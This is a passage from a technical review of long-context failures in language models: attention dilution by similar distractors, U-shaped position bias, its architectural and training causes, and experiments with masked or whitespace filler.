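The gains of 6.0 and 4.5 points are evidence of competition, since the number and length of the passages stayed the same. However, the gain for Qwen was not statistically significant on this measure. Most of the loss remained after the replacement. The four similar passages left in the context could have caused this, as the convex curve would suggest, but so could the 15 low-ranked ones. A test with 19 low-ranked passages would have distinguished between these explanations.

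When the passages were 80 words long, the replacement did not improve Qwen's exact matches. That is weak evidence against competition, because the 19 similar distractors had lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points.

Newer commercial models lose much less. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 270 questions about long documents after adding two or four other documents of 10 to 40 pages each. The random documents had been chosen as similar distractors for other questions, so the random and similar documents were about equally long.

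| Model | Source document only | With 4 random documents | With 4 similar documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 74.8% | 70.7% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4% | 70.7% | 68.2% |

In gpt-5-mini, similar documents lowered accuracy by 4.1 points more than random ones, and by 3.0 points more when there were two of each. The difference was statistically significant when the team combined the two tests. The other models gave mixed results. So over a hundred pages of unrelated text lowered these models' accuracy only a little, and similar text was clearly more harmful to at most one of them.

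The number of similar items matters even when the total length does not change. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested whether models could retrieve the latest value of a quantity, such as a patient's blood pressure, with earlier values as distractors. Each doubling of the number of similar items lowered accuracy by about the same number of points. Dilution by competition predicts a similar pattern, because doubling the number of equally strong competitors roughly halves the target's odds. But the model also has to work out which value came last, so some errors may come from confusion about order.

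Two other studies found effects in the same direction. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) reports that a version of Qwen2.5-7B built for contexts of a million tokens did worse when distractors made up more of a fixed-length context. In *UNREAL* (2026), distractors that a search system retrieved for the question did more harm than the same number of random ones, and the difference grew as the researchers added more of each.

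### More documents in the same space

*More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of documents while keeping the total length constant. Each question came with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs, two to four of which contained the information needed to answer it. The team removed some of the other paragraphs and extended the remaining ones with more text from the same articles to fill the space. The relevant information stayed in about the same place.

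Llama-3.1 and Gemma 2 improved by 5% to 10% when given fewer documents in a context of the same length, while Qwen2 hardly changed. If dilution depended only on the number of tokens, none of the models should have improved. Competition could explain the improvement, since a search had selected the original paragraphs for their relevance to the question, but not the text that replaced them. The models may therefore have improved because the context contained less text related to the question, rather than because it contained fewer documents.

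When the distractors were random Wikipedia paragraphs, the result reversed, and the larger models did better with more documents. This also fits competition if the team filled the space in the same way. Much of the context would then come from the articles that contain the answer, which are on the question's topic, when there were few documents, but most of it would be unrelated when there were many. The study did not measure similarity or attention, though, so difficulty handling many separate documents remains a possible explanation.

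### Which kinds of similarity matter

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest differences between random and similar distractors. The distractor was either a random document, an unrelated chat history or a misleading text that a language model had written for the question. On MultihopRAG, whose questions require several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.0 without a distractor, 81.0 with a random document, 82.8 with an unrelated chat and 33.0 with the misleading text.

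These results are consistent with competition, but the paper does not say that the distractors were equally long. A text written to mislead can also lead a model to the wrong conclusion after the model has found the target. DeepSeek-R1 did not follow this pattern, scoring 41.0 on the same questions with a random document and 63.3 with the misleading text.

Lee and colleagues also found that when they added an irrelevant sentence to simple arithmetic problems, Qwen3-4B attended more to that sentence when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. Competition predicts this, though a model might also return to the distractor more often after its reasoning has already gone wrong.

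Sharing a topic with the target may not be enough to cause errors. In the 300-record test by Ghaffari and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made no errors when the other records gave different facts about the same fictional world. They did make errors when every other record used the target's sentence pattern for a different character.

Accuracy recovered when the records kept that pattern and the characters also shared the target's surname. Claude answered all 32 questions correctly, compared with 32 of 36 when the surnames differed. Extra overlap should make a distractor stronger, so this result doesn't fit a simple link between similarity and competition. But there were only four errors, so the difference could be chance.

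For recent models, removing distractors may bring little benefit. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) shortened contexts for three Claude models and GPT-5.5 while keeping the information needed for the answer. On BABILong, which scatters facts through a long text, the smaller Claude models improved significantly when only a quarter of the context remained. The study reports no such gain for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so dilution probably caused few of their errors on this task.

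## Why does the middle of the context do worse?

Distractors similar to the target explain part of the loss in long contexts, but they don't explain why a model can fail to use a target in the middle yet succeed when the same target is at either end. The softmax itself doesn't depend on position, so accuracy can follow a U-shaped curve only if attention scores, or some other part of the computation, do. Researchers have traced this dependence to the transformer's architecture and to its training data. Both probably contribute, but the effect is small in the best recent models, which suggests that training can remove most of it.

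*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 20 documents, with the target at one of five positions. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
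| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

In 2023, GPT-3.5-Turbo had a gap of more than 20 points between its best and worst positions with 20 passages, though on different questions. GPT-5.2's gap may be due to chance. With 500 questions per language, 2 points is about ten questions, and the best of five positions would usually score somewhat higher than the worst even if position had no effect.

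Larger drops remain on other tasks. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed a school math problem inside about 8,000 tokens of filler that contained solutions. With the problem in the middle, a Qwen model solved 4% of 50 problems, MiMo-v2-Flash 22% and Kimi k2.5 40%. Adding a second copy in the middle left Qwen at 4% but raised MiMo to 70% and Kimi to 92%. When the second copy was at the end instead, all nine tested models scored within 4 points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end.

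If both copies received the same attention scores, a second copy would double the target's odds wherever it was placed. The copy at the end helped more, so the number of tokens cannot be the whole explanation. But this task differs from ordinary retrieval because the model has to work out which problem to solve, and the last one before the answer is a natural choice.

### How a causal mask favors early text

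Text near the start of the context can affect the answer by more routes than later text. The last token can attend to it directly or pick up its content from any token in between that attended to it in a lower layer. The causal mask lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so information can't pass from later tokens to earlier ones.

Three tokens are enough to show the effect. Suppose every token divides its attention equally among itself and all earlier tokens, and each layer replaces a token's vector with the resulting average. After one layer, each token supplies a third of the vector at token 3. In the second layer, token 3 again averages all three vectors, but the vector at token 1 still contains only token 1's content, and half of the vector at token 2 now comes from token 1. Token 1's share of token 3's new vector is therefore (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3, or 0.61, while token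 3's own share is only 0.11.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that this drift continues with each added layer, so the first token's share of the influence approaches 1 and every other token's share shrinks exponentially. In their simplified model, which has only attention layers with bounded weights, the content of the tokens cannot prevent this, because the softmax never gives an earlier token a weight of exactly zero. Letting tokens attend only to a window of recent text slows the drift but does not stop it.

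They also trained small attention-only networks to look up one of eight labeled items. The answer was equally likely to be at any position during training, yet the networks were biased toward earlier items, and the bias was stronger in deeper networks.

### What favors recent text

Position encodings pull in the other direction. With an ALiBi-style penalty of m points per token of distance, Wu and colleagues find that a token's influence at distance d after about t layers is proportional, up to constant factors, to

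(t + d choose d) · e^(−md)

The first factor counts the routes through the layers and grows with distance. The second is the penalty, which eventually outweighs the first. Influence peaks at a distance of t / (e^m − 1), which for 32 layers is about 300 tokens if m is 0.1 and about 3,200 if m is 0.01. They derive a similar formula for rotary encoding, where influence declines much less with distance.

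In these formulas, influence follows a single hump, not a U. In a context shorter than the peak distance, influence rises all the way back to the first token. In a much longer context, the peak falls inside the text, and tokens near the peak have more influence than those at either end. A mask and a position encoding are therefore not enough to explain poor performance in the middle.

The missing part is the residual stream, where each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it, so the last token keeps some of its own content throughout. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga et al., 2026) models each layer as a weighted average of the old vector and the attention output. The table applies this model to the three-token example.

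| Layers | Weight on the old vector | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

With two layers and equal weights, the middle token has the least influence, so influence plotted by position forms a U. With four layers the U disappears, because the causal mask shifts more influence to the start with each layer. The shape depends on the relative effects of depth, the residual stream and the position encoding.

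Herasimchyk and colleagues proved that more attention layers shift influence towards the start, while a stronger residual stream or an encoding that favors nearby tokens shifts it towards the end. They then compared predicted and measured influence in ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. To measure influence, they calculated how much a tiny change to each input token would alter the probability of the predicted next token.

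They measured error as the average distance, in fractions of the context, that influence would have to move to turn the predicted profile into the measured one. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average error was 0.62 when the prediction left out the residual stream and 0.60 when it gave equal weight to the old vector and the attention output. The error fell to 0.09 when they estimated the weights separately for each layer.

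An error of 0.09 does not by itself confirm a U shape. For example, a U-shaped profile that is zero at the midpoint and rises with the square of the distance from it is only 0.125 away from a flat one. However, the paper's plots for Falcon and Qwen3-8B show a U in both the prediction and the measurement.

The evidence for an architectural cause is stronger for the ALiBi models than for the models with rotary encoding. For the ALiBi models, the team removed all content from the attention scores, so the predicted attention depended only on the mask and the distance penalty. The prediction error for Falcon was still only 0.03. For the rotary models, the team used attention patterns averaged from the trained model, which could include a learned preference for certain positions.

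The team also tested this explanation by strengthening or weakening the attention output relative to the residual stream in six models. Influence shifted towards the start or the end as predicted in all 24 comparisons.

### A U shape before training

Even the ALiBi predictions used layer weights measured in trained models. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) argues that this leaves the role of training unresolved, and examines networks with random weights instead. In these networks, queries and keys have no learned relationship, so each token spreads its attention almost evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, as in the three-token example.

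For a long context and no residual stream, Chowdhury derives the influence of text at a fraction x of the way through the context. After H layers, relative to the average, it is

(ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer, all positions have the same influence. With two layers, text 1% of the way into the context has 4.6 times the average influence, and text at the halfway point has 0.69 times the average. Adding the residual stream produces a separate spike in influence at the last token.

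Chowdhury measured the same U-shaped pattern in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 network with 2,048 tokens of input. The rank correlation between predicted and measured influence was 0.99. Removing the rotary encoding made almost no difference, since rotating random vectors does not change how they are distributed. The U was deeper in the trained network, where the ratio of highest to lowest influence was about 1,000, compared with 100 before training.

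But this result explains less about retrieval than its shape suggests. In Chowdhury's formula, influence falls steadily from the first token to the second-to-last, and only the last token stands out. In a retrieval prompt, that token is part of the question or the words introducing the answer, not part of a document. An untrained network would therefore give the last of 20 documents less influence than the tenth. In *Lost in the Middle*, however, the last document often had an advantage over those in the middle.

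The advantage at the end of the context appears to come from training. Chowdhury reports that in the trained network, the last 10% to 15% of the tokens, or about 200 to 300 tokens, had high influence. So the architecture alone can explain the start of the U, but the end depends on what the model learns.

Theorists also disagree about how general the U shape is. Chowdhury calls it structurally inevitable in deep models, but does not claim that training can never overcome it. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, find that neither a causal mask nor a residual stream guarantees a U shape. The mask can amplify early positions by an amount that depends on the trained weights. The residual stream can carry an existing preference for recent text back through the layers, but does not create one. Their sufficient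 conditions for the middle to have less influence than both ends depend on the weights, the data and how the model reads out its answer.

The two results are compatible. Chowdhury's proof assumes uniform attention, which training replaces with attention that depends on content. Huan and Yuan allow for any trained weights, so they can draw fewer conclusions. For a trained model, the theory supports a tendency but not a fixed curve.

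Influence also differs from retrieval accuracy, as both Chowdhury and Herasimchyk et al. acknowledge. A document can have little average influence on the next token but still determine the answer to a question about it.

Dream-7B is a diffusion language model, which generates text by refining many tokens together. It has no causal mask, so tokens can attend in both directions. *Prefilling-dLLM* (2026) found that it retrieved answers perfectly from every position in contexts of up to 4,000 tokens, twice its training length. At 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, it was more accurate for targets near the response, and targets at the start had no advantage. This fits the view that the causal mask favors early text, but Dream-7B also differs from ordinary language models in other ways, and the test used only 30 samples per position.

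### What models learn about position

If training produces the U-shaped curve, changing where the useful information appears in the training data should change the curve. Wu and colleagues tested this by training their small networks with the answer always at the first or last of the eight positions. Two-layer networks with a position encoding learned to favor both ends, even without a causal mask, and did worse in the middle. Networks with a causal mask but no position encoding learned to favor only the start.

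When Wu and colleagues spread the training answers evenly over all positions, no U-shaped curve appeared. Training on ordinary text may teach models to attend to both ends of the context, since documents often open with their subject and the next word usually depends on the words just before it. But Wu and colleagues did not measure this, so their experiment shows only that a bias in the training data is enough to produce the curve.

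Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a second paper titled *Lost in the Middle*, found that a model can learn to favor the start even when its training data doesn't. They trained GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns, using two tasks from research on human memory. In free recall, the model has to repeat the whole list in any order, so every position is equally important. In running span, it has to repeat only the last one to seven items.

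Models trained on free recall tended to begin with the first items, which psychologists call primacy. Models trained on running span were better at recalling the most recent items, which is called recency. Two GPT-2 models trained on both tasks showed a U-shaped curve in their recall of the whole list.

Recency is simple to explain here, because the combined training tested the last items more often. It tested the first items no more often than the middle ones, so primacy must come from something in the model that favors the start. In free recall alone, this preference affected only the order of the answers, because accuracy was nearly perfect throughout the list. It affected accuracy only when the model also had to meet the other demand.

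To find the source of primacy, Salvatore and colleagues trained two other architectures on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads the list one item at a time, also favored the start, but T5, whose encoder lets every item attend to all the others, did not. Primacy therefore probably comes from reading left to right rather than from the causal mask in particular.

Attention sinks may partly explain why recall is worse in the middle. When the team disabled attention in layers with a strong sink on the first token, the two GPT-2 models no longer showed the U-shaped recall curve, but recall also fell across the rest of the list. Disabling all attention in a layer removes much more than the sink, so this result is weak evidence about the sink's role.

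Llama-3.2 1B recalled the combined lists almost perfectly and showed no clear U in accuracy, though it still tended to start from either end. In a related task where models filled in missing parts of a sequence, its U was much shallower than GPT-2's. The same training demands can therefore greatly reduce mid-context accuracy in one model while barely affecting it in another.

### Distances that training rarely covers

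Training also gives models much less practice with distant text than with nearby text. A sequence of L tokens contains L − 1 pairs of neighboring tokens but only one pair at the greatest distance. Even if every training sequence filled the whole window, only a quarter of all pairs would be more than half a window apart, and about 6% would be more than three quarters of a window apart.

Real training data contains even fewer distant pairs because many documents are short. In *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined a common training dataset cut into sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. Less than 20% of token pairs were 1,024 or more tokens apart, and less than 5% were 1,536 or more apart.

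They then trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters, one on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens and the other on up to 4,096. At regular intervals, they measured the longest context in which each model could find at least two of four hidden numbers. Both models reached 1,280 tokens after about the same amount of training at that distance. The model with longer training sequences reached 1,400 tokens after 400 billion training tokens, while the other needed about a trillion.

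This explains why models favor recent text but not why performance is U-shaped. In most of the 13 open models that An and colleagues tested, failures were concentrated in the first third of the document, the part farthest from the question. In Llama 3.1 8B, retrieval became much worse at distances above 90,000 tokens.

In the original U-shaped curve, by contrast, accuracy was high at the start of the context. The passages in that experiment filled only about a quarter of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 16,000-token window, whereas An and colleagues tested models up to the limits of their context windows. An advantage for early text may therefore persist at moderate distances and disappear at distances that were rare in training.

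An and colleagues improved retrieval without retraining the models. Their method, STRING, replaces the largest distances in the position encoding with smaller ones that were common in training, while keeping the true distances between neighboring tokens. For example, a token 120,000 positions away might be encoded as if it were 80,000 positions away. On the test with four hidden numbers, the average score of seven models rose by 18 points.

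The number of tokens in the softmax stayed the same, so that number alone cannot explain the earlier failures. But STRING changes the scores of distant distractors as well as the target's, and An and colleagues did not report how much attention the target gained.

### Attention to the middle

Position can affect retrieval through the attention scores or through other parts of the computation. Only an effect on attention scores is directly related to dilution, and attention measurements provide some evidence for such an effect.

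Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) measured attention by document position in *Found in the Middle*, which shares its title with the paper on a replacement position encoding. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model 20-document prompts like those in *Lost in the Middle*. Averaged over layers and heads, attention was high for documents at the start and end and low for those in the middle. The pattern remained after they shuffled the documents, so it did not come from the order of the search results.

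The content of the documents still affected how much attention they received. The tenth document received more attention when it was the target than when it was a randomly chosen document. When Vicuna missed a target in the middle, its wrong answer most closely resembled one of the ten most-attended documents 74% of the time. This links attention to the model's errors but does not show which caused the other.

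Hsieh and colleagues modeled the attention on a document as its relevance plus a bias for its position. To estimate the bias, they placed the same dummy document at each position and measured how much attention it received. They then estimated a real document's relevance by subtracting the dummy's attention at the same position from the real document's attention.

When the target was in the middle of 20 documents, it was among the three most-attended documents only 21% of the time, not much better than the 15% expected by chance. After the correction for position bias, this rose to 68%. The model's attention therefore contained considerable information about which document was relevant, but the bias had obscured it.

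How this bias affects the dilution formula depends on whether it is added to the attention shares or to the scores before the softmax. Reducing the target's score by a fixed amount multiplies its odds by the same factor at any context length, but reducing its share by a fixed amount does not. Hsieh and colleagues tried an additive model of the shares and an additive model of their logarithms, which is closer to a bias in the scores. The two fit almost equally well, with rank correlations of 0.76 and 0.75, so these data cannot settle where the bias is added.

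Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Basin*, found a similar U-shaped pattern in the attention from the question to the documents in all the models they tested. The pattern disappeared when they removed punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]".

Architecture alone can't easily explain this result. The mask and the residual stream work the same way whether or not the text has visible document boundaries, so the models must have learned to treat the first and last items of a list differently. Chowdhury's network also had spikes of influence at document boundaries after training but not before. But removing punctuation and capital letters makes the text unusual in other ways, which may have disturbed attention too.

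### What correcting for position achieves

If low attention causes the failures in the middle, raising it should reduce them. In the last 16 of 32 layers, Hsieh and colleagues redistributed attention among the documents according to their corrected relevance, keeping the total attention on the documents unchanged. The table shows accuracy with 20 documents before and after the change. SynthWiki consists of invented articles about fictional people, so the models could not answer from memory.

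| Model and questions | Target first | Target in the middle | Target last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, Natural Questions | 71.9% → 66.4% | 47.3% → 56.2% | 50.7% → 51.8% |
| Tulu, Natural Questions | 56.9% → 57.2% | 35.3% → 43.1% | 46.6% → 61.5% |
| Vicuna, SynthWiki | 53.7% → 57.8% | 43.6% → 51.2% | 60.2% → 68.8% |
| Tulu, SynthWiki | 80.4% → 82.2% | 60.3% → 75.2% | 95.8% → 96.1% |

Accuracy in the middle rose by 8 to 15 points, but in every row it was still 10 to 21 points lower than at the better end of the context. So either the correction was incomplete or attention was not the only problem.

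The method may also do more than remove position bias. Tulu gained 15 points on Natural Questions with the target last, where it already did better than with the target in the middle. The new weights come from a softmax over the relevance estimates, with a setting that controls how strongly it favors the highest-ranked documents. The method could have reduced dilution by sharpening attention on those documents. A test that sharpened attention by the same amount without correcting for position would show how much of the gain came from sharpening and how much from removing position bias.

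Moving the documents is a simpler remedy. Yi and colleagues measured which positions received the most attention in a model's lowest layer, then put a search system's top-ranked documents there. The table shows average accuracy for ten models with five documents per question.

| Order of the documents | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.57% | 32.75% |
| Most relevant first | 42.63% | 32.85% |
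| Most relevant last | 43.55% | 34.50% |
| Most relevant at both ends | 42.85% | 32.10% |
| Matched to measured attention | 44.72% | 34.72% |

The attention-based order beat a random order by about 2 points, but it beat putting the most relevant document last by only 1.2 and 0.2 points. Placing relevant documents at both ends, which should help if accuracy follows a U-shaped curve, barely raised accuracy on one set of questions and lowered it on the other. With five documents, these models seem to have had a mild bias toward text near the end of the context rather than a strong weakness in the middle.

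Reordering has produced larger gains with more documents, though not reliably. When Hsieh and colleagues sorted 20 documents by the attention each received, Tulu's average accuracy on SynthWiki rose from 78.8% to 94.2%, while their own correction raised it to 84.5%. On Natural Questions, the same sorting lowered Tulu's accuracy from 46.3% to 44.6%. Sorting works only if attention identifies the relevant documents, and correcting attention for position may not fully ensure that it does. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) estimates a separate bias curve for each prompt and concludes that correction is not enough to sort the documents in one pass.

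### How dilution magnifies a position bias

Suppose the target has a margin of s at a favorable position, and moving it to the middle lowers its score by b. With N distractor tokens that all have the same score, the logarithm of its odds is

log odds = s − b − log N

A penalty of 2 points therefore has the same effect as multiplying the number of distractors by e², or about 7.4. The table extends the earlier example to more lengths, with a margin of 10 at the end of the context and 8 in the middle.

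| Distractor tokens | Attention mass at the end | Attention mass in the middle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.02 |

The difference in attention between positions is greatest when the target receives about half the attention mass. It shrinks as the context grows further, because the target then gets little attention at any position. If accuracy follows attention mass, the U-shaped curve of accuracy by position should deepen as the context grows and then flatten at a low level.

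In a real context, position also changes the scores of the distractors. If a tenth of the distractors are in favored positions and score 2 points higher than the rest, they receive 45% of the distractors' total attention weight. Moving the target to the middle lowers its score and leaves it competing with distractors in better positions.

Existing accuracy data only partly support this prediction. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the gap between the first and middle positions grew from 16 points with 10 passages to 22 with 20, and hardly changed between 20 and 30. In Hsieh and colleagues' experiments, going from 10 to 20 documents had no consistent effect on the gap between the middle and the better of the two ends. On SynthWiki, the gap grew from 13 to 35 points for Tulu but shrank from 20 to 17 for Vicuna.

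A gap that grows with context length would not prove that dilution was responsible. The middle of a longer context is also farther from the question, and that distance may increase the penalty on its own.

### An experiment to separate them

Because rotary encoding depends on position numbers, a researcher can change the apparent distance between two tokens without adding text. Skipping 15,000 position numbers between the target and the question encodes them as if 15,000 tokens had been inserted between them, but adds no terms to the softmax denominator. Conversely, putting extra filler before the target enlarges the denominator without changing the target's distance from the question.

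Combining the two gives four conditions. Each should begin with the same opening passage, so the target never has the advantage of coming first.

| Condition | Dilution alone | Position bias alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short context | High attention mass | High attention mass |
| Filler before the target | Same score, lower mass | No change |
| Skipped numbers after the target | No change | Lower score, lower mass |
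| Filler after the target | Same score, lower mass | Lower score, lower mass |

The researcher would record the target's attention score in the retrieval heads separately from the combined weight of all other tokens. If both mechanisms operate independently, placing filler after the target should lower the target's log odds by the sum of the falls in the second and third conditions. If the score falls even with filler before the target, something other than distance has changed the query or the key. In BlockSearch, for example, the target's score fell even though its position numbering stayed the same.

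This design captures bias from the position encoding but not all of the causal mask's effect, which depends on real tokens that information can pass through. Researchers could measure the remaining effect by comparing filler before the target with filler after it, at the same total length, and subtracting the loss from skipped position numbers. Skipped numbers are also unusual input for a trained model, so they might cause errors themselves. A gap before the target would test this because it leaves the target's distance from the question unchanged.

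## Can a model find the target and still answer wrongly?

Dilution and position bias both explain wrong answers as the result of too little attention on the target. A model can also retrieve the target's content through attention and still answer wrongly. Experiments suggest this happens, mainly on questions that require reasoning, but some of the best-known results are weaker evidence than they appear.

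This question is hard to answer partly because researchers use different signs that a model has found the target. Some look for a trace of the target in the model's internal vectors, some ask the model to recite it, and some measure the attention on it. None of these guarantees that the model could use the content when it produced its answer.

### Reading the target's location from inside the model

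Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, tested whether the target could be identified from the residual stream. They gave Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and a Gemma model the two tasks from *Lost in the Middle*, with 100 key-value pairs or 30 documents per prompt. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to identify the target pair or document from the vector at the prompt's last token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers for each possible answer and picks the one with the highest sum.

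On the key-value task, the probe on the best layer was almost always right, even when the model gave a wrong value. On the document questions, the best probe was more accurate than the model's answers at every target position. The team called this gap "know but don't tell". Targets in the middle took more layers to become readable, and the later the layer where the probe's accuracy peaked for a position, the less accurate the model's answers were for that position.

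The comparison favors the probe, however. It only had to choose one of 100 locations, while the model had to reproduce a random 128-bit value. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that locating a document differs from being able to cite it. They also reported the probe's accuracy at the best layer for each position. When the target document was in the middle, accuracy declined after that peak, so part of the location signal had faded before the model produced its answer.

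A probe can also detect a signal that is too weak for the model to act on. If a head gives the target 5% of its attention, the target contributes only a small part of the head's output, but a classifier trained on many examples may still detect it. Dilution could therefore produce the same gap between what the probe detects and what the model answers. The team also did not test whether altering the signal changes the answers, so the model might not use it at all.

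### Reciting a problem without solving it

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) used a stricter sign of retrieval, which was whether the model could copy a problem word for word. In a separate run, the model had to answer the problem. They split short problems into two parts and put up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between them. For multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the problem text came first and the four options last.

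With 30,000 tokens of essays in between, Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, as many as with no added text. But its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 39.0%, when guessing would give 25%. In a synthetic task, Mistral 7B had to add three of 50 variables whose values were listed. At 30,000 tokens it recited the problem perfectly 99% of the time but gave the right sum only 2% of the time, down from 68% without the essays.

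The recitations show that the model could retrieve the text, but not that it did so when answering. A model that is copying can use the words it has just written to find the next one, and it only needs one token at a time. The MMLU answering prompt limited the response to the number of the correct option, so the model had to read and solve the whole problem before writing anything. It may have attended to the problem much less in that run than when reciting it.

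One example in the paper does look like a failure after retrieval. In the problem, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 + 46. After 25,000 spaces comes the question, which is to find x3. The model restated these facts and worked out that x2 is 100. It then wrote that it could not determine x3 because it did not have the value of x2. That value was already in its answer, so the distance back to the original problem cannot explain the mistake, though the spaces could still have taken some attention.

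As a remedy, Du and colleagues had models recite the relevant text and then solve the problem in a new prompt without the long context. With about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school math problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o, a stronger commercial model, gained up to 4 points on document questions from RULER. The new prompt removes the distractors, the distance and the length together, so the gains are consistent with every explanation. But they show that the models could often retrieve the text and solve the problem when they did these separately.

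### Distractors that the model cannot see

Du and colleagues masked the added tokens to eliminate distraction completely. Masking removes these tokens from the softmax, so they receive no attention and add nothing to the denominator. The softmax then covers exactly as many tokens as in the short prompt. Only the position numbers differ, because the question keeps the numbers it would have after 30,000 visible tokens.

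Masked distractors therefore cannot dilute attention. If dilution were the only cause of the losses, masking should have returned accuracy to its short-prompt level. With 30,000 masked tokens, accuracy was still 7.9 to 50 points lower, depending on the model and task. This is the strongest evidence that dilution is not the only reason models fail in long contexts.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 added tokens. GSM8K consists of school math problems and HumanEval of short programming tasks. The starting accuracy is from the essay experiment and varied by up to 6 points in the other experiments.

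| Model and task | Accuracy with nothing added | Essays in between | Whitespace in between | Masked tokens in between | Whitespace before the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sum of variables | 96.0% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |
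| Mistral, sum of variables | 68.0% | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 | −17.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6% | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 | −7.9 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1% | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 | −10.1 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8% | −34.8 | −11.0 | −7.9 | −9.8 |

Dilution may still account for part of the losses. On the sum of variables, visible essays lowered Llama's score by 35 points more than masked tokens did, and Mistral's by 32 points more. This task is the closest of the four to retrieval, because the model must pick three values out of a list of 50. On the other three tasks, Llama's score fell at most about 3 points more with essays than with masked tokens. These differences would measure the effect of visible text only if masking had no side effects.

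The masked runs also do not show that the models had retrieved the problem. The large jump in position numbers can lower the target's attention score and shift attention to the question's tokens, and Du and colleagues report recitation scores only for contexts with visible essays. The masking result counts against dilution but does not establish their broader conclusion that length hurts performance independently of retrieval.

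Larger commercial models were mostly more robust when the added text was whitespace. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on MMLU and Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9, and both still solved every sum. Claude fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Claude probably often failed to answer in the required form, which is a different problem from choosing the wrong option.

### Does masking test length or position?

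Liu argues that a context full of masked tokens differs from one full of harmless text because masking creates a jump of thousands of positions between two stretches of visible text, which does not occur in training. To measure the effect, Liu ran the secret-code task with neutral filler visible and with the same filler masked.

At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B almost always answered correctly with visible filler, but only 48% to 54% of the time with masked filler. When the filler was random numbers, accuracy fell by 46 points with the numbers masked and did not fall with them visible. Accuracy with masked filler also fell as the context grew, from 93% at 8,000 tokens to 73% at 24,000 and 52% at 32,000.

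Dilution predicts the opposite, since only visible filler adds to the softmax denominator. Distance alone cannot explain the result either, because the target is equally far from the question in both versions. The harm must come from the empty gap itself. Visible filler tokens may pick up some of the target's content in lower layers and pass it forward, which masked tokens cannot do. The effect also varies in size between models and was much smaller in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

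Liu repeated the masking experiment on MMLU with two other models, and accuracy fell by 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens. Du's measurement has therefore been replicated in other models, and the dispute is about how to interpret it. A smaller comparison on MMLU used Qwen2.5-1.5B and 4,096 tokens of context.

| Added text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Visible neutral text | 57.5% |
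| Masked neutral text | 53.9% |
| Visible whitespace | 36.0% |

Masking again did more harm than visible text, but whitespace was by far the worst. The number of tokens cannot explain the difference, because neutral text of the same length lowered performance by only 1.6 points. Thousands of consecutive spaces may be so unlike ordinary training text that they disrupt the model. If so, whitespace is not the minimal distraction that Du and colleagues intended. Still, the result shows that text with no competing content can badly damage performance on a task other than simple retrieval, which Liu acknowledges.

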